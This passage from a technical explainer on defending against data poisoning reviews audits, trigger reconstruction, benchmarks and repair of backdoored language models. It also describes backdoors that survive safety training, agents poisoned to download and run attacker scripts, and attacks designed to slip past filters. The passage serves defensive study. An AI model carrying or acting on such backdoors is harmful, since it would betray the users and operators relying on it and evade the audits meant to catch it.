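Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models trained on their pro-Reagan data, with an unpoisoned Gemma 3 as the control. In direct questioning, they asked open-ended questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" In a prefill audit, which was possible only with open models, they wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. For both audits, GPT-5 judged whether something seemed off about the answers. The researchers also used Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions the suspect model over several turns and another judges the conversation.

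Direct questioning raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned models and 30% of evaluations of the control. Prefill audits gave mixed results, and Petri's scores for the poisoned models were close to its scores for the control. Direct questioning and prefill audits did much worse on models that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and Petri again showed little difference between these models and the control.

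The 30% rate for clean models matters if poisoned models are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned, and rejects any model that looks suspicious in a single evaluation. At the rates above, the auditor would reject all 10 poisoned models and about 297 clean ones. Repeating the evaluation and comparing the results with those of a clean model from the same family would work much better, since rates of 100% and 30% are easy to tell apart.

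An auditor who still has the training data can also use it to choose questions for the model. Rosser and colleagues' method for finding a data set's hidden theme returned labels such as "US politics", which would suggest asking about presidents.

### Reconstructing a trigger

When the trigger is unknown, a defender can try to work it out from the model. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of other classes to t. A mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ supplies the new colours:

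x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search then minimises

average over clean pictures of L(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

where f is the classifier, L is the loss, ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask and λ controls how strongly the search prefers small masks. If an attacker has taught the model that a small square means "airplane", the mask for that class should be much smaller than the others.

To decide what counts as much smaller, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly score for each class:

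score(t) = | ‖m_t‖₁ − median | / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a mask's size and the median size. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follows a bell curve. Suppose ten classes need masks of size 20, 78, 82, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 101 and 105. The median is 91 and the MAD is 8, so the class with the mask of 20 scores about 6, and no other class scores above 1.2. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

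This method can flag clean models and miss backdoored ones. A natural feature, like the junco's beak, can give a clean class an unusually small mask, and a planted trigger may be too large to stand out. EX-RAY removes many of the false alarms by comparing the trigger with the real difference between two classes, but Liu and colleagues describe cases where it fails. In one clean model, two traffic signs were so similar that a small, arbitrary change could turn one into the other. The change resembled no particular feature of either sign, so EX-RAY treated it as planted. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, so EX-RAY mistook the trigger for a natural one.

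### Why language models are harder to search

A language model has no short list of classes to test, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by getting the model to output poisoned examples from its training data. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned parts especially well.

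The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It finds pieces of text that recur in those outputs, then tests each piece as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to leave three signs inside the model or in its output:

- The trigger's tokens interact mainly with one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
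- The model's next words become more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner recovered working triggers for several kinds of backdoor in a broad range of models. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

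The method assumes that the attacker introduced the backdoor through fine-tuning and that the model has memorised text containing the trigger. It would find much less evidence in the *Phantom Transfer* models. Their training data had no repeated trigger phrase, so a leaked example might be just a short, correct answer about software.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as the information that the year is 2028, rather than by an exact string. They assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Their method finds a change to the model's internal activity that produces this behaviour, then looks for known concepts that resemble the change. It recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

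### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well defenders can recover triggers. They fine-tuned six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways: answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a negative tone, or write negatively about one famous person. Some triggers were fixed words such as "pls", while others were a writing style or the subject of the conversation.

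The defender in this benchmark has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for. They don't have the training data, the trigger or a clean version of the model, and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor.

In a post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does, because models already contain countless harmless triggers, such as the phrase "Respond Spanish:", and a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues is a partial counterexample. It doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, because the model's memory of its poisoned examples is a trace of at least some backdoors.

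The simplest method in the benchmark adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the true trigger. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers put the true trigger in the pool and added each candidate at the position used in training. A real defender could find a single token like "pls" by going through the vocabulary, but trying every pair from 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates. If the trigger is any conversation about a particular person, no such search would reveal it unless the auditor already suspected that person.

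Ranking first can also be weak evidence that a string is the trigger, because many other strings may work too. In one backdoored Llama model, the typical random string got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. In another Qwen model, so many other strings worked better that the true trigger ranked 345th.

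The researchers also tried methods that use gradients to construct a prompt that causes the unwanted behaviour. These never recovered a trigger, but instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues examined how the input affects the parameters that carry out a behaviour. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly a model with parameters θ represents refusal on input x. The matrix

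M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

records how a small change to the input alters each parameter's effect on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is high when refusal depends heavily on those parameters. For a candidate trigger c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the model's normal refusal mechanism. Keeping only successful candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the post's results, a search that used this kind of score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods.

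Some triggers are easier to find because related inputs also activate the backdoor. One Llama model learned a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden, but phrases that named Donald Trump or Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore notice the backdoor behaviour without guessing the right politician.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the version of the benchmark at the ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, one warning sign was an unusual score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors that suppressed refusal lowered the score, while those that changed a model's tone raised it, sometimes by about 10 percentage points. But the researchers measured these changes against a matching clean model,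 which the defender in their setup doesn't have.

Being easy to jailbreak is another warning sign, and an auditor can test for it without a clean model. But it doesn't establish that anyone sabotaged the model, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. An auditor might still reasonably refuse to deploy such a model.

### Probes and before-and-after comparisons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its representations. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and that defenders usually lack these prompts.

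A probe for misbehaviour in general may also miss a backdoor because it measures the wrong internal direction. Hughes and colleagues found that the direction linked to a refusal-suppressing backdoor seemed unrelated to the model's ordinary direction for not refusing. They also found that, for most models, the strength of the refusal direction differed too little between clean and backdoored versions to be useful for detection.

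A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for changes more broadly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits from subliminal learning. The comparison is particularly useful when the training data looks harmless, because the auditor examines what the model learned and doesn't have to find anything wrong with the examples.

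*Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from the parameters. It argues that methods based on a model's internal activity need suitable inputs, and even a large, varied set of test prompts may not include anything like the trigger. Developers often release parameters but not training data, so a method that needs only the parameters would apply to many more models.

Some backdoors involve no poisoned data, so even a perfect data filter would miss them. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues studied backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a few neurons. Without a clean version of the model for comparison, detectors developed by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. This result may not carry over to poisoned data, because edits to a few neurons may leave a more distinctive pattern than ordinary training does.

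An attacker who controls training can try to hide these changes as well. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original on prompts without the trigger. Excluding models that this training ruined, backdoors that changed a model's tone still worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors that suppressed refusal worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in similar models trained normally. An attacker who supplies only data can't impose this extra training goal.

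### Backdoors that survive clean training

The safety training that normally follows pretraining may not remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code or a hostile message when a trigger appeared, and the backdoors remained after standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way, made the backdoors harder to detect.

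Those researchers controlled the training that created the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic attacker, who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The three stages of this training were fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

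The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of characters placed in text the agent would read. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

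| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The strongest backdoor survived three stages of clean training. Its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low before the first stage because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. An audit of the pretrained model could therefore have missed a backdoor that became obvious after clean fine-tuning.

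The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. That makes sense for an attacker, who may get many chances and needs only one to work, but the success rate per attempt could be much lower. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the figure would be about 93%.

The same arithmetic applies to an auditor. If a behaviour appears with probability p on each attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it is

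n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p when p is small. A behaviour that occurs on 1% of attempts takes about 300 tries. This applies only to prompts that contain the trigger, since no number of attempts will reveal a behaviour that never occurs without it.

The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the command, even with the trigger present. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the researchers' own test prompts with the trigger removed. General ability was unaffected. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

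Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison in the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger. With 0.0005% of the text poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the original poisoning rate. These low rates are uncertain because each came from a single training run, and poisoning more of the text (0.01%) gave a lower rate of 0.8%. The backdoor partly survived, but it would be much less reliable for an attacker. It is also unclear whether behaviour more complex than a fixed command would survive as well.

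### Repairing a model

Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, because examples without the trigger do little to change the model's response to it. A defender who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary inputs and train the model to answer them correctly. Neural Cleanse does this with the trigger patches it reconstructs. A defender who can't identify or reconstruct the trigger has to rely on some other assumption about the backdoor.

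Pruning, which removes parts of a network, assumes that a backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this assumption on their benchmark. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, reduced the success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another type of layer reduced it to 7%. Both methods also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter.

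Pruning to remove backdoors that made a model's tone negative also damaged the model's general abilities. Removing half of the components reduced the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also reduced the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. At 90% removal, the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score fell to the level of random guessing. A model this damaged may be writing nonsense, which could affect how the judge rated its tone.

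Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They say the mechanism behind some of this unlearning resembles a backdoor. This gives defenders a reason to check whether an "unlearned" behaviour returns under other conditions, although the study didn't test the removal of planted backdoors.

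A defender can also apply a steering vector while the model runs, without changing its parameters. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction taken from a published probe worked no better than random directions. No single change switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests missed some of the damage steering did to the models' written answers.

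*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) reports better results with a different way of finding the direction. Its method separates the harmless meaning of prompts from other parts of their representations, and it worked against several leading attacks. The two results are compatible if success depends on how the defender finds the direction, but they don't support steering as a general repair.

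The most encouraging repair result comes from Locphylax, presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026. The defender adds a known backdoor to the suspect model, which tends to draw the unknown backdoor's representations towards those of the known one. Further fine-tuning can then weaken both. Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. The tests used backdoors that researchers had planted with triggers, so they don't show whether the method would remove a general preference with no trigger, like those in *Phantom Transfer*.

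A low attack success rate can also mislead. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that some tests check only whether a model still produces one exact sentence. If a backdoor makes a model write "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" and the repaired model writes "We are sorry" instead, the test counts the repair as a success. A defender should check whether the model now gives a normal answer when the trigger is present, and whether it remains useful on other prompts.

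Someone who finds a problem after fine-tuning can often avoid repair by going back to the earlier model and fine-tuning it again without the suspect data. That doesn't help if the poison was in the pretraining data. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, restricting what the agent can access and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures can stop a malicious command even if nobody finds its trigger. They don't protect against a model that quietly favours one country in its answers, because it can do that without running any commands.

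## Testing a defence and judging a claim that data is clean

Most evidence about defences comes from experiments in which researchers plant the poison themselves, so the results depend heavily on which poison they choose and what they measure. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or a collection of handwritten digits, but only about 20% on ImageNet. Most tests used mislabelled poison with simple, visible triggers. Few used clean-label poison, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues tested selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than the original papers had reported.

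### A test procedure

A defender who wants to know whether a filter would work on their own data can test it as follows:

1. Write down what the attacker can change and what they want to achieve.
2. Plant several kinds of poison in separate copies of a clean data set: overt poison, clean-label poison, and poison that spreads a faint signal over many examples.
3. Choose the filter's cut-off using other clean data.
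4. Filter each copy. For comparison, remove the same number of examples at random from an identical copy.
5. Train a model on each version, and also on the unfiltered and the clean data.
6. Measure the behaviour the attacker wanted, along with ordinary performance.
7. Repeat the training with different random seeds.
8. Have someone who knows the defence design poison to get past it.

Writing down the attacker's access keeps a defender from relying on a result about a different threat. In their study of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who add training examples, edit a model's parameters, publish an add-on for other people's models, or upload data to a fine-tuning service. A data filter does not protect against edited parameters. The attacker's goal matters too, because a backdoor that must survive further training is harder to create than one that only has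 to work once.

The attack also has to work on the undefended model. Li and colleagues tried a backdoor that was supposed to carry over from one language to another. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the attack failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Any filter tested on those small models would have appeared to stop it.

Each kind of poison tests for a different weakness. If a filter misses overt poison, it may simply have a bug or a badly chosen cut-off. Clean-label poison shows whether the filter relies on wrong labels to detect poison. Poison spread as a faint signal across many examples shows whether the filter can detect a pattern that no single example reveals.

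Setting the cut-off on clean data keeps the test from using information a real defender lacks, such as the true amount of poison. The clean data should resemble the suspect data, because a filter that rarely flags long essays may often flag short answers.

Removing examples at random shows how much of a filter's effect comes from having less data. After Draganov and colleagues removed a random 10% of their pro-Catholic data, GPT-4.1 Mini named Catholicism in 66% of its answers. After the basic word-frequency filter, the figure was 72%, so the filter did no better than random removal. The random removal should be as large as the filter's. The researchers' classifier, trained on real poison, reduced the rate to 34%, but it may have discarded around 80% of the data. Some of that drop could be due to the smaller training set, and only a random removal of the same size would show how much.

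Retraining is necessary because a detection rate does not measure the effect of the remaining poison. A filter that removes 95% of 5,000 poisoned examples leaves 250, which may be enough for a working backdoor. A defence can also work despite a low detection rate. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolated only 1% of the training data when 10% was poisoned, and still made most of the attacks fail.

The tester then has to measure the behaviour itself, since general tests may miss it. Sun and colleagues studied poison that makes a model insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title, with no separate trigger. The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the original models' scores by one percentage point on average, and the chosen content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers on other tasks. A tester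 who didn't try the poisoned task would probably have considered the models normal.

A good measurement also checks for simpler explanations. Draganov and colleagues asked models to name their *least* favourite things as well as their favourites, to see whether training had made the models mention the target more often regardless of the question.

Repeating the test with several seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training, guards against mistaking a lucky run for a working defence. GPT-4.1 named Stalin in 33% of its answers after random removal but in only 10% after the basic word-frequency filter. However, the filter had flagged just 4.2% of the examples, a version tuned to the poison left the rate at 20%, and the basic filter made no difference for GPT-4.1 Mini. Variation between training runs may well explain the 10% result. Sampling more answers from the same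 trained model wouldn't settle this, because it measures randomness in the answers, not in the training.

Training is expensive, so testers often use few seeds. If a defence works in all five runs of a test, it could still fail in up to 45% of future runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in ten runs would lower that limit to 26%.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

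Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) made an early case for adaptive tests in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, published in a journal in 2022. They examined filters that discard unusual training examples, including those far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, or with a high loss. These filters defeated every existing attack they tried.

They then designed attacks with the filters in mind. With 3% of the data poisoned and the filters in place, a spam detector's error rate rose from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The filters failed because they relied on each poisoned example looking strange by itself, as random errors in data tend to, and an attacker can choose the examples together so that none stands out. The assumption about loss also failed, because a model trained on the poison can fit it well.

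These experiments used simple linear classifiers, and the attacks aimed to cause general errors rather than a backdoor. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues accept that a real attacker might know less, but argue that a defence should still work against one who knows this much. Later work on neural networks, such as the tests of SPECTRE against attacks designed to avoid separation, supports their general point.

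Testing a defence against an ordinary attack can also understate the danger if the poison is chosen carelessly. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) warns that many defences have been tested only against randomly or crudely selected poison, which can make them look much stronger than they are.

One successful attack in an adaptive test proves that the defence can fail, although the practical risk is smaller if the attack needed information that outsiders can't get. If every attack fails, the test shows only that the testers did not succeed with the time, computing power and knowledge they had, so a report should state all three.

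An oracle defence instead gives the defender the extra knowledge. If it fails, as the informed judge did against *Phantom Transfer*, a less informed version of the same filter is unlikely to do better. Success is weaker evidence that a filter would work in practice. GPT-5, for example, scored perfectly on coded examples, but it already knew the code.

### When almost everything flagged is clean

Even a filter with good test results can be hard to use when poison is rare. Suppose a data set has one million examples, of which 250 are poisoned, and the filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag about

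- 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238 poisoned examples
- 0.05 × 999,750 ≈ 49,988 clean examples

That makes about 50,000 flagged examples, fewer than 0.5% of them poisoned. About 12 poisoned examples remain in the data. In general, if a share π of the data is poisoned, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned is

π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.024%.

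A person who spent one minute on each flagged example would need more than 800 hours to find the 238 poisoned ones, assuming they could recognise them. They also couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the data set contained any poison, because the poison adds only about 225 flags. A clean data set of this size would produce about 50,000, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 220 in either direction.

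The defender could instead delete everything the filter flags. Losing 5% of a large, general collection may be acceptable, and 12 poisoned examples may be too few for an attack whose strength depends on their number. But an attacker who expects the filter can submit more. If the filter detects 95% of poisoned examples, an attacker who submits about 5,000 would still get 250 through, and those 5,000 would make up only 0.5% of the original data.

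A second filter with the same rates would leave fewer than one of the 12 survivors on average if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, but they are often related. Poison that reads like ordinary text may get past a perplexity filter and a language-model judge for the same reason, and then the second filter adds little except more false alarms.

### What an empty sample shows

A supplier may say that reviewers read 300 randomly chosen examples and found no poison. If a share p of the data is poisoned and the reviewers recognise every poisoned example, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is

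(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 300, this falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The sample therefore rules out poisoning rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but it does not rule out lower rates. In a set of one million examples, 1% is 10,000.

If only 250 of the million examples are poisoned, a sample of 300 has about a 7% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers would need to read about 12,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

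These calculations also assume that the reviewers never miss poison. If they recognise only 5.8% of poisoned examples, the highest rate the informed judge achieved on the main *Phantom Transfer* data, then finding no poison in a sample of 300 would still allow for a poisoning rate of up to 17%. If they can't recognise the poison at all, the size of the sample makes no difference.

A defender can measure how well reviewers recognise poison by secretly adding known poisoned examples to the data they review. If the reviewers find 20 out of 20, their true recognition rate for that kind of poison is probably at least 86%. This figure doesn't apply to other kinds, so a reviewer who spots every mislabelled truck may still miss a hidden preference for one country.

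### Results that look better or worse than they are

After a defence is applied, a model may pass a test with one known trigger and still have a backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that correctly repair security flaws in ordinary software. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models repair the flaw but also insert a line that prints the word "Hacked". The trigger is the project itself, which the models recognise from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. The models also learned to behave normally on other operating-system kernels. A tester who tried a list of suspicious phrases, or even a few similar projects, could easily miss the backdoor.

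A defender needs to know an attack's worst result as well as its average, because an attacker would choose a version that works. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models on data with ten poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones. The success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and versions of the attack, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the version that worked best on them, and one reached 91.5%.

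Averaging over targets causes the same problem. With the classifier trained on real poison, the average success rate over the four *Phantom Transfer* targets was about 32%, compared with 60% after random removal. The defence eliminated the preference for Stalin and left the preference for the United Kingdom unchanged, but a report that gave only the two averages would suggest that it had roughly halved the poison's effect.

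A success rate also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so its headline figure may be much higher than the rate per attempt. Even at a rate of 2% per attempt, an agent that meets the trigger 1,000 times would misbehave about 20 times. Comparing two defences is fair only if both tests allow the same number of attempts per prompt.

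### What provenance adds

An example's history may help show whether it is poisoned when neither its content nor a test can settle the question. Banerjee, in a post for *The Substrate*, a newsletter on computing policy, defines integrity as a guarantee that nobody has tampered with a model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. He warns that poisoned examples may leave no obvious traces in the finished model. Records made before and during training can provide evidence that the model doesn't contain.

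A digital signature shows that a file came from someone with a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. A version record can include a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. With such records, a defender can detect a substituted file, find every model trained on a suspect version, and go back to an earlier version of the data.

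The record helps only if somebody checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four widely used coding agents that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. The agents were supposed to install one reviewed version of each plugin. They looked up the right version number but never verified that the code they received matched it.

A known source isn't proof of clean content either. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI, a public repository for Python software, contained code that stole login credentials. This was a software attack, but an attacker who took over a trusted publisher's account could also poison a data set.

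Knowing who supplied each example makes sampling more efficient. Suppose each of 1,000 contributors supplied 1,000 of the million examples, and all 250 poisoned ones came from one of 50 new contributors. If the defender read 12 random examples from each new contributor, 600 in total, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one was poisoned. A random sample of the whole set would need 12,000 examples for a similar chance. The defender must still be able to recognise a poisoned example when reading it.

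An attacker could avoid this check by spreading the examples over many accounts. Limiting how much each person can contribute would make the attack take more work, but only if the defender can stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts.

### Outside data and checkpoints

Outside data should be reviewed on its own before anyone mixes it with trusted data, because a suspect source is much easier to trace or remove while it is still separate. The mixture then needs testing too, since clean data can strengthen some backdoors.

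Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, need a separate review. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attacks on the post-training supply chain can hijack coding agents. The researchers, from Microsoft's security and AI red teams, warn that both poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. A company that screens every training example but downloads its starting model without checking it is therefore still exposed to poisoned checkpoints.

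Clean training data doesn't show that a checkpoint is free of backdoors, because an attacker can also write one directly into the model's neurons. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough. The technique requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), so a complete and accurate record of the training data would contain no sign of it. To detect the edit, the defender would need a hash of the parameters from the end of training or an inspection of the model.

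A malware scan is not enough to show that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from behaviour that the model has learned. A scanner that looks for code can't be expected to flag parameters that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

Provenance has a similar limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that checking hashes can't reveal a harmful effect in a file's meaning. The hash would still match if the data was poisoned from the start, or if an honest supplier had unknowingly used a biased model. A provenance record therefore also has to cover how the supplier generated and selected the examples, and the defender still has to trust whoever wrote it.

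| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The filter catches 95% of poison" | Detection rates for each kind of poison, the false positive rate on similar clean data, and the expected number of poisoned examples left |
| "The filter stops the attack" | The behaviour of retrained models over several seeds, compared with random removal of equal size, with results for every target |
| "The filter works against an informed attacker" | An adaptive test that states the attacker's knowledge, time and computing power |
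| "We checked a sample and found no poison" | The sample's size, how the reviewers drew it, and how often they recognise known poison of the relevant kind |
| "The data comes from a trusted source" | Verified signatures and hashes, and a record of how the supplier generated and selected the examples |
| "The checkpoint is safe because its training data was clean" | A verified link between the training run and the exact parameters, plus tests of the model itself |
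| "The model has no backdoor" | No finite set of tests can prove this; tests can support a narrower claim about named behaviours, inputs and numbers of attempts |
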